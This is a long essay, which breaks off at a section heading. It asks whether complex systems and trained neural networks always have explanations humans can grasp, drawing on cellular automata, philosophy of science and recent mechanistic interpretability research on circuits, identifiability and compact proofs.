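# Whether every complex system has an explanation humans can understand, and what counterexamples would show

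## The question and the terms it needs

Scientists who study complex systems such as cells and storms usually assume that the behaviour of these systems has an explanation, and that a person could understand it once someone had found it. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that explains a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it, assume the same about networks with billions of adjustable numbers. The assumption has served science well, but some results in mathematics and computer science seem to count against it. No algorithm can answer every question in certain classes, and some strings of digits have no description shorter than themselves.

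How much a counterexample would matter depends on the exact assumption it contradicts. The strongest form of the assumption is the universal claim that every behaviour of every complex system has an explanation humans can understand.

### The universal claim and its quantifiers

Written out in full, the claim is that for every complex system S, and for every behaviour B of S, there is an explanation E that meets some standard and that a human can grasp. In logical notation:

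∀S ∀B ∃E (E explains B in S to the required standard, and a human can grasp E)

Philosophers call B, the particular fact or behaviour to be explained, the explanandum. "Every" and "there is" are the quantifiers, and changing either produces a different claim that needs different evidence.

Changing "every system" to "most systems" requires choosing a way to count systems, and the answer may depend on that choice. Almost all the tables of digits that could be filled in at random have no pattern, while most tables in a physics handbook do. Weakening "every behaviour" to "at least one behaviour" makes the claim almost too easy to satisfy, since even a very disorderly system tends to have some regularity that a person can explain. The order of the quantifiers also matters, because a separate explanation for each behaviour is a much weaker requirement than one explanation that covers them all.

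The claim that an explanation exists can also turn into the claim that someone can find it. The second claim depends on who is searching, what method they use, and how much time and other resources they have, none of which the original claim mentions.

"Humans can understand" also needs defining, because the answer depends on what time and tools people are allowed. An unaided person can grasp very little in an afternoon. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) conjecture that what matters in an intelligent system's behaviour is human-understandable, given enough time, memory devices and other cognitive tools. They call this view explanatory optimism. Allowing such aids seems sensible, since hardly anyone follows a long proof without paper. It is less clear whether a team's understanding should count, because if ten people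 each understand a tenth of an explanation, it is not obvious that any of them understands the thing explained.

Interpretability research needs only a restricted version of the universal claim, namely that most of the behaviour that matters in some named class of systems, such as trained neural networks, has an explanation humans can understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi observe that if researchers could not understand most of a model's concepts, it would be unclear how interpretability research could proceed.

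The restricted claim is more plausible but harder to define precisely. "Most" needs a measure, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi mention the share of variance explained as a candidate but leave the proper definition to later work. "Matters" depends on the purpose, because someone who wants to steer a model roughly needs a less detailed account than someone who wants a guarantee about it. If a defender can declare every unexplained behaviour unimportant after the fact, nothing could count against the claim, so whoever proposes it should name the class and the behaviours beforehand.

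### Systems, states and trajectories

Researchers have no agreed definition of a complex system. A workable definition is a system of many parts that interact repeatedly, with nothing directing the whole, so that the behaviour of the whole is not obvious from the rule for a part. For example, bees keep a hive cool by each responding to the heat where it is, and no bee manages the temperature of the whole hive.

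A learned system is a complex system whose details come from a training procedure rather than a designer. The main example is the neural network, a mathematical function with a great many numerical weights. Training adjusts these weights by small amounts until the outputs improve, without anyone specifying how the finished network should do its task.

Many of these systems are also dynamical systems. A dynamical system is a set of possible states with a rule that gives the next state from the present one. If the rule is f and the system starts in state x₀, it passes through x₀, f(x₀), f(f(x₀)) and so on. This sequence is its trajectory. (Where time is continuous, as for a pendulum, the rule gives the rate of change instead.) A network processing an input fits the definition if the state is the pattern of activity in the current layer together with the layer's number. A network in training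 also fits, but its state is the whole set of weights. Explaining why a network gives a particular answer is therefore different from explaining why training produced a network that gives it, though the two are easy to confuse.

The Game of Life, which the British mathematician John Conway devised in 1970, is a dynamical system small enough to run by hand. Its state is an infinite grid of square cells, each live or dead. Every cell has eight neighbours, counting diagonals, and all cells change at once by this rule:

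- A live cell with two or three live neighbours stays live.
- A dead cell with exactly three live neighbours becomes live.
- Every other cell is dead at the next step.

The best-known pattern is the glider, which has five live cells. Here is the same four-by-four patch of grid at five successive moments, with # for live and a dot for dead:

```
step 0     step 1     step 2     step 3     step 4

. # . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .
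. . # .    # . # .    . . # .    . # . .    . . # .
# # # .    . # # .    # . # .    . . # #    . . . #
. . . .    . # . .    . # # .    . # # .    . # # #
```

At step 0 the top cell and the bottom-left cell have one live neighbour each, so both are dead at step 1. The left cell in the second row and the cell below the middle of the third row are dead at step 0 but have exactly three live neighbours each, so both become live. Each later step also removes two cells and adds two. At step 2 the shape is a mirror image of the original, and at step 4 the original shape returns, one cell further right and one further down.

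After 4,000 steps on an otherwise empty grid, the glider will be a thousand cells right and a thousand cells down from where it started. Anyone who has followed this cycle can predict that without working out the steps in between. By almost any standard, the cycle is a short explanation of the glider's movement.

Now take a different five-cell pattern, the R-pentomino:

```
. # #
# # .
. # .
```

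*What Can We Learn about Engineering and Innovation from Half a Century*, by the physicist Stephen Wolfram, shows this pattern spreading into a complicated mess, releasing a glider after 69 steps, and settling down only after 1,103. Wolfram calls much of what happens in between hard to understand. The grid, the rule and the number of live cells at the start are the same as for the glider. So it makes little sense to ask whether the Game of Life as a whole "has an explanation", because the glider's drift has one and the figure of 1,103 may not.

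The Game of Life is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all update by one local rule. Elementary cellular automata are simpler still. The cells stand in a single row, each is 0 or 1, and a cell's next value depends only on its own present value and those of its left and right neighbours. Three cells with two values each can stand in 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 arrangements. A rule has to give one output bit for each of the eight and nothing more, so eight bits fix the rule completely, and there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Wolfram numbered them by reading the eight outputs as a binary number:

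| Left, centre, right | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 90 (01011010) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rule 30 (00011110) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Under Rule 90, a cell is 1 at the next step when exactly one of its two neighbours is 1. From a single 1, the successive rows form nested triangles, in which the 1s mark the odd numbers in Pascal's triangle. This gives a shortcut for computing any cell without working through the earlier rows. Rule 30 gives a different output for only two of the eight possible combinations of a cell and its neighbours. From the same start it produces a jumble, and nobody knows a comparable shortcut for its middle column.

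Philosophers have long used cellular automata in debates about emergence, free will and determinism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cellular Automata* covers. They matter here because a person can know the exact and complete rule and still be unable to say why a pattern behaved as it did. Neural networks are similar but far larger. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that researchers know every weight of a network, can compute its output for any input and can intervene anywhere inside it with perfect precision, yet do not understand it.

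### The objection from step-by-step simulation

The universal claim is trivially true if step-by-step simulation, which means running the system's own rule from its starting state, counts as an explanation. Suppose someone asks why the R-pentomino takes 1,103 steps to settle and receives 1,103 drawings of the grid, each of which follows from the one before by a rule that a child could check. The drawings contain no errors or gaps, and a patient person with graph paper could verify them all with, at a rough estimate, several hundred thousand neighbour counts.

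The same move works for neural networks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe the "straightforward explanation" of a network's output y on an input x, which is a trace of the whole computation. The trace amounts to a formal proof that the network gives y for x, and one exists for every network and every input. If traces count as explanations, then everything a deterministic system does over a finite time has an explanation, each step of which a human can follow. (A finite run need not settle a claim about all future time, such as that some pattern never dies out.) The universal claim would then be very nearly true, but uninteresting.

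Ayonrinde and Jaburi reply that traces are typically not good explanations, because they are neither concise nor illuminating. The forum post *An Analogy for Interpretability* argues similarly that a person who memorised all the weights of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, would not have interpreted it, and most people would surely agree.

A trace has two faults. Its length grows with the size of the system and the time it runs, and it covers only one starting state. If one cell of the R-pentomino is moved, all the drawings may have to be redrawn, and the old drawings don't show which changes would have made a difference. The glider's cycle, by contrast, covers every undisturbed glider at every moment in four steps.

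Yet the account of the glider is partly a simulation, since it consists of four steps worked out by hand and the observation that the shape then recurs. So a standard of explanation has to allow some simulation, but not one as long as the behaviour it is meant to explain. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest a similar test for networks: the length of an explanation should grow more slowly than the number of weights and should not depend on the number of inputs, so a collection of traces, one for each input, would fail.

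A standard can also be so strict that the universal claim becomes trivially false rather than trivially true. In the essay *When the government conducts meticulous scrutiny*, a commentator argues that even with perfect information, nobody can predict a complex system without doing the work the system would have done, and suspects that neural networks will stay fundamentally illegible to human reason. Computer scientists know of systems whose future nobody can compute substantially faster than by running them, a property called computational irreducibility. But this makes a system illegible only if understanding it requires predicting it in detail, which is doubtful, since people know why a kettle boils without being able to predict individual bubbles.

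### No explanation, none that anyone can find, none that anyone can grasp

Even under a standard that avoids both extremes, someone who asks for an explanation may fail to get one for quite different reasons.

A complex system may have no explanation that meets the standard, in which case no person or machine could find one. One such system would refute the claim that every complex system has an explanation humans can understand, and the claim would fail even if readers had unlimited intelligence.

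An explanation might exist that nobody can find, perhaps because the search would outlast the universe. Such a case would refute the claim that humans can always find an explanation, but not the claim that one always exists. Ayonrinde and Jaburi are careful to conjecture only the second claim. They grant that finding an explanation may take a lot of computation, and they expect arguments for their view to resemble existence proofs, which show that something exists without producing it.

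Someone might instead find an explanation that no human can grasp, because it is too long or relies on concepts that no human could acquire. This would refute the claim that humans can understand every behaviour, but not the claim that every behaviour has some explanation. *An Analogy for Interpretability* raises the possibility that researchers might untangle a game-playing network into circuits that make sense one by one, but lack the mental computing power to see how the circuits together win. However, finding one explanation that humans can't grasp doesn't show that there isn't another they can, just as an unreadable proof of a theorem does not rule out a readable one.

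These situations are hard to tell apart in practice, because in each of them the enquirer has no usable explanation. A similar problem arose in the Game of Life, where an oscillator is a pattern that returns to its starting form after a fixed number of steps, called its period. Wolfram recounts that people found the first oscillator with period 19 only in 2023, more than fifty years after they began looking. In 2022, the record of failed searches was the same as it would have been if no such pattern existed. A neural network behaviour that nobody has yet explained is in the same position. To count as a counterexample, it needs an argument that an explanation cannot exist, or that nobody could find or understand one.

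How much a counterexample refutes also depends on the claim it is used against. Conway conjectured that no pattern in the Game of Life with a finite number of live cells could grow without limit, and offered fifty dollars to whoever settled the matter by the end of 1970. That November, a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology led by Bill Gosper won the money with the glider gun, a pattern that produces a new glider every thirty steps forever. This one pattern disproved the conjecture, but it is still true that most starting patterns eventually settle into stable or repeating debris and a few departing gliders.

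A single automaton that humans cannot understand could refute the universal claim about explanation, just as a single counterexample could refute Conway's conjecture. To weaken the narrower claim about trained networks, someone would have to show that the kinds of networks people actually train often resist explanation in the same way, and that they do so in the behaviour that matters.

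## What counts as an explanation for scientists and interpretability researchers

Whether a system is a counterexample depends on what counts as an explanation. The standard has to exclude step-by-step simulation and include clear cases such as the glider's cycle. Since the 1940s, philosophers of science have argued about the rest of the standard without settling on one account. Each of the main accounts fits some examples very well and at least one badly.

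### Laws, mechanisms, interventions and compression

In 1948 the philosophers Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed that an explanation is a deduction. Its premises must be true, at least one of them must be a general law, and its conclusion must be the fact being explained. For example, all metals expand when heated, and a stove heated a metal rod, so the rod expanded. The law also can't be true only by accident. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) gives the example of a statement that every member of a certain school board in 1964 is bald. Even if this is true, it doesn't explain why any one of them is bald.

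The deductive account of explanation allows explanations that run in the wrong direction. We can deduce the length of a flagpole's shadow from the height of the pole, the angle of the sun and the fact that light travels in straight lines. But we can also deduce the height of the pole from the length of the shadow, and nobody thinks the shadow explains why the pole is ten metres tall. The account also counts step-by-step simulation as an explanation, since each drawing of the R-pentomino can be deduced from the rule and the previous drawing.

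Many philosophers of biology and neuroscience look for mechanisms instead. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) describes a mechanism as entities and activities organised so that they produce or maintain a phenomenon. On this account, the rod gets longer because heat makes its atoms vibrate more vigorously, so they sit further apart on average. This explains how heat lengthens the rod, which the law about metals does not.

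However, we can ask the same "how" question about any part. A neuron fires because ion channels open and close, the channels have their own mechanism, and the account gives no rule for where to stop. It also works poorly when the details of the parts make no difference. Sugar spreads evenly through a cup of coffee as molecules collide countless times, in a different pattern in every cup. The spread is even because evenly mixed arrangements vastly outnumber all the others, and a list of collisions would only obscure this.

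James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003) bases explanation on interventions. An explanation should show what would have happened if one variable had been changed in a way that affected other things only through that variable. A pendulum's length explains its period because shortening the string speeds up the swing by an amount the formula gives. The account also shows why a flagpole's height explains the length of its shadow and not the reverse. Sawing off the top of the pole shortens the shadow, but shining a lamp on the shadow doesn't change the pole.

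Mathematical facts are harder for this account. Each number in Pascal's triangle is the sum of the two above it, so it is odd exactly when one of those two is odd and the other is even. Rule 90 makes a cell 1 exactly when one of its two neighbors was 1 and the other was 0, which is why its 1s mark the odd numbers. This is a good explanation, but nobody can intervene on arithmetic to see what would change.

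Daniel Wilkenfeld argued in 2019 that understanding is closely related to compression. As Ayonrinde and Jaburi summarise the idea, a person understands a set of observations if they have a more concise explanation from which they could reproduce the observations or predict new ones. Ten thousand readings of an ideal pendulum's position reduce to one equation and a starting position and speed. An older idea, unification, is similar: a good explanation covers many facts that had seemed unrelated. Ayonrinde and Jaburi measure this by comparing how well an explanation E predicts several observations together with how well it predicts each one separately:

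co-explanation(E) = log [ P(x₁, …, xₙ | E) / (P(x₁ | E) × … × P(xₙ | E)) ]

Suppose two coins both land heads, and let E be the explanation that each coin is fair but a hidden link makes them always land the same way. Under E, each coin has a 1/2 probability of landing heads, and the probability that both do is also 1/2, rather than the 1/4 for independent coins. The ratio of 1/2 to 1/4 is 2, so the co-explanation is one bit (using base-2 logarithms).

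Zip files are an awkward case for the view of explanation as compression. A zip file is shorter than the original document and reproduces it perfectly, but it is hard to see how it would help anyone understand the document. Adding a requirement of prediction doesn't quite solve the problem. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) counts a pattern in data as real when some finite description is shorter than listing the data and also predicts it much more reliably than chance. A zip file may well pass this test, because the predictions can be about data already in hand. Freeborn's subject is whether networks understand the world, rather than whether people understand networks. More usefully, he treats understanding as a matter of degree, with pure memorisation at the bottom of the scale. If that is right, many complex systems will have partial explanations, and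 asking only whether a system has an explanation is too crude.

### Describing, explaining and understanding

People who wag both index fingers left and right together, like windscreen wipers, find that above a certain speed the fingers slip into a mirror-image movement. In 1985 Hermann Haken, Scott Kelso and Herbert Bunz published a dynamical model of this. The state is φ, the difference in phase between the fingers, which is 0 for the mirror-image movement and π for the windscreen wipers:

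dφ/dt = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ

Near φ = π, a small deviation grows or shrinks at the rate a − 4b, so it dies away if b/a is greater than 1/4. The model assumes that b/a falls as the fingers speed up. Once it falls below 1/4, any small deviation grows until the fingers reach the mirror-image movement at φ = 0. That movement is stable at every speed, so the fingers do not switch back when they slow down. People's fingers behave as the model predicts, both in switching and in not switching back.

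The Haken-Kelso-Bunz model is an equation describing how two wagging fingers switch from parallel to mirror-image movement as they speed up. David Kaplan and Carl Craver argued in 2011 that it describes this behaviour without explaining it, because its variables don't correspond to parts of the nerves or muscles. Defenders reply that the equation can be used to answer what-if questions and applies well beyond fingers. Experimenters have also found a similar switch in pairs of people who swung their legs while watching each other. Since the two people share no nerves, the wiring can hardly be the whole explanation in that case. Williams and colleagues note that much of the wider debate depends on how broadly one defines "mechanism".

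The best available account of a storm or a crowd is often an equation for a few overall quantities. Whether such equations count as explanations matters for the claim that every complex system has an explanation humans can understand. If they do, many more of these systems have one.

Henk de Regt argues that scientists understand a phenomenon only through a theory that is intelligible to them, meaning that they can see roughly what follows from it without doing an exact calculation. For example, someone who knows that a gas consists of moving molecules can see why heating a sealed container raises the pressure inside, because the molecules move faster and so hit the walls harder and more often.

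But a theory can be intelligible and wrong. Eighteenth-century chemists reasoned fluently about phlogiston, a substance they believed escaped from burning things, but it does not exist. We should therefore require a theory to be accurate as well as possible to work with. People's ability to work with a theory also depends on their training, so a theory that is opaque to one generation may be obvious to the next.

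### The standard in mechanistic interpretability

Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic interpretability as the study of neural networks through explanations that meet four conditions:

- **Model-level.** The explanation concerns the network itself and not the software around it, such as the procedure that picks the next word from the network's list of probabilities.
- **Ontic.** It refers to things that really exist inside the network. An explanation on which the aether knocked a pen off a desk would fail, however neat its chain of causes.
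- **Causal-mechanistic.** It follows a chain of causes from start to finish without gaps. "The cube is heavy because it consists of tungsten atoms" refers to real things but leaves out the steps.
- **Falsifiable.** It makes predictions that a test could contradict.

The first condition leaves out much of what people want to know about AI. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that an account of one network may not explain a system that combines several networks and tools, just as a study of one bird may not explain a flock.

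The second is difficult to check, because nobody can see which patterns of activity inside a network correspond to anything. Ayonrinde and Jaburi borrow three criteria from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. Suppose a researcher thinks that some pattern represents a text being in French. The pattern should carry information about whether the text is French. The network should use this information, so that removing the information makes the network worse at its task. Finally, it should be possible to make the network misrepresent the text's language. If the researcher inserts the pattern while the network reads English, the network should become more likely to treat the text as French.

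Nothing in the four conditions limits length. A complete trace of a network's computation concerns the network, refers to real quantities, has no gaps and is easy to test. So the conditions admit step-by-step simulation, and something else has to exclude it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi do this by separating valid explanations from good ones. In *Evaluating Explanations* they list virtues that make one valid explanation better than another, of which they consider simplicity, success on new data and being hard to vary the most important. The physicist David Deutsch proposed the last of these, and they define it with the quantity

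hv(E) = log Acc(E) − k(E)

where Acc(E) is the probability that E gives to the observed data and k(E) is a measure of E's complexity. An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit would increase this quantity. Someone who adds a special exception for every failed prediction gains a little accuracy each time, but usually pays more than that in complexity.

Another central requirement is faithfulness. Two children may both answer 144 when asked for twelve times twelve, one by remembering a table and the other by adding up twelve twelves. A description of the first child's method would correctly predict the second child's answer but be wrong about how she got it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call agreement on outputs behavioural faithfulness and agreement on the steps explanatory faithfulness. For a neural network, an explanation predicts some activity sᵢ at each layer i, and it is explanatorily faithful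 over a set of inputs to the extent that sᵢ closely matches the network's real activity xᵢ at every layer. Below, "faithfulness" means explanatory faithfulness, the stronger kind, unless otherwise noted.

An explanation can match a network more or less closely, so a claim to have explained a network is incomplete unless it states the precision of the match. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote Dmitry Vaintrob, who wrote that one can only interpret a neural network "at a given scale of precision". They add that one must choose a metric for precision, and that the choice depends on what the explanation is for. An explanation at the highest possible precision would reproduce the network's noise along with everything interesting. The restricted claim about trained networks may therefore be true at one precision and false at another.

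### Many explanations that fit equally well

Researchers have explained the same behaviour in incompatible ways, even though the four conditions and faithfulness should in theory let them tell a right explanation from a wrong one. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), by Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda, examined small networks trained to combine elements of a group, for instance to work out the result of performing one shuffle of five objects after another. The paper concluded that the networks turn each shuffle into a matrix and multiply the matrices. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) recreated the set-up for shuffles of five and six objects and instead explained the networks' behaviour using cosets, the equal-sized blocks into which a smaller group divides a larger one. Both explanations had seemed valid, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that the mechanisms are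 inconsistent with each other.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked how common this is. In statistics, a model is identifiable if the data can single out one set of values for its parameters. They asked whether the usual tests in mechanistic interpretability can single out one explanation in the same sense. They chose networks small enough for a computer to list the candidate explanations. The first had two hidden layers of three neurons each, and its task was XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

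Researchers search for explanations in two ways, and Méloux and colleagues tried both. One is to find a circuit, meaning a part of the network that does the task on its own, and then work out what its neurons compute. Méloux and colleagues ran every sub-network as if it were a complete network, and 85 of them computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates, such as AND or OR, that were consistent with the neurons feeding into them. They found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

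The other way is to start from an algorithm and look for where the network carries out its steps. XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not both", or as "A without B, or B without A". To test a proposed placement, Méloux and colleagues changed an intermediate value in the algorithm, made the corresponding change to the neurons, and checked whether the outputs still agreed. They tested only two algorithms and found 159 placements that passed perfectly, including some for each.

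As the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement of an algorithm. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked.

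Some of these multiple explanations probably pass because the tests are weak. If two parallel pathways in a network can each do the task, a circuit containing only one of them passes, even though the network uses both. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows that adding interventions on single components leaves only one explanation in this case. But the algorithm-first search already used interventions and still accepted two different algorithms. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter tests that require an explanation to account for all of the network's states and justify anything it leaves out. They doubt that preferring simpler explanations would be enough, since this could not pick out a single explanation in their experiments.

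The picture is less clear in language models, where nobody can list all the candidate explanations. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found the same lack of uniqueness in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters from the open Pythia family. However, the different circuits were functionally interchangeable, which suggests that the search was finding versions of one mechanism. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven defensible choices in the analysis and found circuits that were not interchangeable. Uniqueness may also depend on the model's confidence. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in three families of language models, and found that alternative circuits were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

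Researchers disagree about whether a network has one true explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that a network which generalises contains a unique ideal explanation, and that researchers should aim for it. Williams and colleagues think the search for a single correct way to divide up a network is misguided, and would judge each division by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists already accept something similar, since the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions.

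Finding 45,543 explanations for one behaviour is consistent with the universal claim, which requires only at least one explanation for each behaviour. But it weakens researchers' confidence in any explanation they have found. Two explanations that agree on every test so far may disagree about an untried input or intervention, and people usually worry most about the untried cases.

### Proof length as a measure of understanding

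*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) proposed a way to score explanations numerically. Someone can always prove that a network answers at least a certain share of inputs correctly by trying every input. But if they know how the network works, they should be able to skip most of the cases, so a shorter proof of an equally good guarantee is evidence of better understanding.

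Their test case was a very small transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It reads four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and outputs the largest. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, and testing them all would not have been feasible with more than four numbers. The team trained 151 of these networks from different random starting points, and the networks averaged 99.92% accuracy.

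The researchers used ordinary interpretability methods and found that the networks pay more attention to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to. Each increase of one in a number multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4, so the largest number usually gets most of the attention. The researchers then wrote 102 proof strategies that relied on this account to different degrees. When a strategy didn't include an explanation of what some part of the network does, they assumed the worst possible behavior for that part.

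| Proof strategy | Accuracy guaranteed (average) | Operations needed | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 99.92% | 2⁴⁷ | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic: check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 95.31% | 2²⁵ | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic: also use the account of attention and copying | 70.2% | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
| Quadratic: replace more of the network with cheap approximations | 28.3% | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |

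The last column gives the number of free parameters still needed to describe the network's behaviour, assuming the structure used in the proof is correct. The cubic proof works because any of these networks that answers correctly on certain simple inputs must also answer correctly on the more varied ones. The proof takes about four million times less computation than trying every input, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. The next reduction is a much worse trade-off, cutting the computation by a further factor of about 16 but lowering the guarantee by another 25 points.

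Some of the shorter proofs treat the network's attention as depending only on the size of each number, which is nearly but not exactly true. Among proofs of the same type, the guarantee also tended to be tighter for networks to which this simplification was more faithful.

However, the grade also depends on the proof technique, so a poor guarantee may reflect a clumsy proof rather than a poor explanation. Without one algebraic trick for adding up worst cases, the sub-cubic guarantee fell from 70.2% to 34.9% with about the same amount of computation, although understanding of the network had not changed.

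A deeper problem is what Gross and colleagues call structureless noise. The parts of the network that their account left out had little effect in practice. But they didn't know why the small errors don't build up from one part of the network to the next, so they had to assume in the proof that the errors did, which in some cases made the guarantee worthless. They speculate that there is often no short, human-readable reason why such errors don't build up. If so, a network's reliability could depend on something that has no such explanation.

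Compact proofs later helped with the dispute about shuffles. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) found that both earlier explanations had missed much of the networks' internal structure, and combined them into a fuller one. The new explanation led to good guarantees for a large fraction of the networks. Many of the networks for which the proofs failed did not fit the explanation, so the failures were informative.

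These networks are all tiny. In 2025, Ayonrinde and Jaburi still described scaling the method to much larger networks as an open problem, and other methods are also hard to scale. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), mechanistic explanations are often incomplete, and most current methods for finding circuits explain the choice of a single token (a word or piece of a word) rather than a whole response.

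### A working test in five parts

These accounts can be combined into a working test. An explanation of a complex system's behaviour should be:

1. **Accurate at a stated precision.** It gets the explanandum right to within a margin fixed in advance.
2. **Shorter than the system.** For a neural network the comparison is with the full list of weights. The rule of a cellular automaton may fit into eight bits, so there the comparison is with a record of all the states it passes through during the behaviour.
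3. **Cheaper than simulation.** Working out the explanandum from the explanation takes substantially less computation than running the system.
4. **Able to answer what-if questions.** It says how the behaviour would change if the starting state, the input or some part of the system were different.
5. **Graspable by a person.** Someone with time, training and ordinary aids such as paper can follow it and use it to reason.

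The requirements are most useful when applied together. A computer that can rerun a network can answer any what-if question about it, but it has to run another simulation for each one. A zip file is short and accurate, but no person can reason with it. The one-sentence account of the network that finds the largest of four numbers does well on every requirement except precision. Anyone who knows it can predict nearly every answer without running the network, but it does little to explain why one particular network gets a particular input wrong.

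Researchers disagree about each part. Ayonrinde and Jaburi require an explanation to match the network's steps as well as its outputs. A pragmatist would accept any explanation that lets people predict and control the network, as long as its purpose is clear. Under the working test, whether the steps must match depends on what is being explained. If the question is how a network reaches its answers, the explanation must get the steps right.

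Which explanation is shorter depends on how one measures length. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish the number of things an explanation mentions, the number of bits needed to write it down, and its Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. The choice matters for sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity down into a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers who use them normally judge simplicity by how few features are active. Judging it by bits instead reduced the autoencoders' tendency to split one feature into many, and gave a principled way to choose the size of the dictionary.

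For Gross, a central requirement is that an explanation let us derive the fact it explains with little work. His slides, *guarantees driven mechanistic interpretability*, even equate "mechanistic" with whatever allows a more compact explanation. Others would object that explaining is different from predicting, since we can explain why a kettle boils without predicting its bubbles. Here too, it matters what is being explained. An explanation of why water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain has to make that fact easy to derive, but it doesn't have to account for the bubbles.

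The dispute about the finger-wagging model recurs over what-if questions. Kaplan and Craver would want the answers to come from the system's real parts, while dynamical modellers are satisfied with a few overall variables. The what-if requirement needs to be somewhat looser when the thing being explained is mathematical, because arithmetic cannot be otherwise, though one can still ask what would follow from a different rule or starting row.

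Some researchers would drop the last requirement, since a computer can check a proof or use an explanation that no person will read. De Regt holds that an explanation nobody can work with provides no understanding. The universal claim is about what humans can understand, so it needs this requirement.

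## Arguments that an explanation must exist

A standard for explanations doesn't settle whether every complex system has an explanation that meets it. Most researchers who assume that one always exists rely on experience rather than argument, but philosophers and scientists have offered several arguments over the past three centuries. None of these arguments succeeds completely, so they don't rule out counterexamples, but some make the restricted claim about trained networks more plausible.

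### The principle of sufficient reason

The most ambitious argument starts from the principle of sufficient reason, which holds that every fact has a reason why it is so and not otherwise. The German philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz (1646–1716) gave the principle its name. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Principle of Sufficient Reason* (2010) writes it as

∀x ∃y Ryx

where Ryx means that y is a sufficient reason for x. If the principle is true, there are no brute facts, meaning facts that have no explanation. A complex system's behaviour is a fact, so it too must have an explanation.

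Leibniz's principle of sufficient reason looks much like the universal claim, but it leaves out the requirement that humans can understand the explanation. Leibniz left this out on purpose because he thought we usually cannot know the reasons. He believed, for example, that Caesar crossed the Rubicon because crossing it was part of the complete concept of Caesar, but that only God could see this.

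The French philosopher and physicist Émilie du Châtelet gave an argument in 1740 that may link the existence of reasons to our ability to find them. If two balls balance on a pair of scales, we conclude that they weigh the same. We could not conclude this if scales sometimes stayed level for no reason. Some commentators think the argument also shows that humans must be able to discover the reasons, because otherwise a cause we could never detect might be holding the scales level. But this assumes we need to be certain that the balls weigh the same, when high confidence would be enough. It is also hard to see why the world should be understandable to any particular creature.

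The philosopher Michael Della Rocca argues for the principle in *Adventures in Rationalism*, starting from arguments most people already accept, in which we reject a possibility because it would be inexplicable. Archimedes assumed that a balance with equal weights at equal distances stays level, because nothing would make one side go down rather than the other. Derek Parfit imagined a surgeon who puts the two halves of one person's brain into two new bodies, producing two people who each have all the original person's memories. Neither has a better claim to be the original person, so Parfit concluded that neither is.

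Della Rocca then asks why we should not reason the same way about existence, and insist that something must explain why each existing thing exists. This is the principle of sufficient reason. Anyone who accepts the argument about the balance but rejects the one about existence has to say where the line between them falls. If there is no reason to draw the line there, its position is itself a brute fact, and an opponent can't assume brute facts when arguing about whether there are any. Della Rocca first published this argument in *PSR* (2010). In *A New Defense of the Principle of Sufficient Reason* (2023), he defended one of Leibniz's arguments against the common charge that it begs the question.

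It seems reasonable to draw the line between the balance and existence in general. We trust the argument about the balance because we know a lot about levers, and everything we know suggests that a difference in outcome needs a difference in weight or distance. We don't have similar knowledge about existence, and in some parts of physics the evidence points the other way. On the usual reading of quantum mechanics, one of two identical radioactive atoms can decay today and the other next year, with nothing to explain the difference.

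The principle also implies that nothing could have been different, which most philosophers find unacceptable. Suppose we join all the truths that could have been otherwise into one statement, C. According to the principle, C has a reason, R. Della Rocca assumes that a reason makes what it explains inevitable. If R had to be true, then so did everything in C, which contradicts the way we chose C. If R could have been false, it is one of the truths in C and so has to explain itself, which Della Rocca thinks only a necessary truth could do. So no truth could have been otherwise, and Della Rocca could not have worn a different shirt on the day of his talk. He accepts this, and also concedes that the principle may ultimately undermine itself.

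Even if we accept all of this, we can learn little about complex systems from the principle. In a deterministic system, each state is a sufficient reason for the next. The 1,103 drawings of the R-pentomino therefore give a sufficient reason for the time it takes to settle, but they are what the working test excludes.

### A Game of Life pattern that can only come from itself

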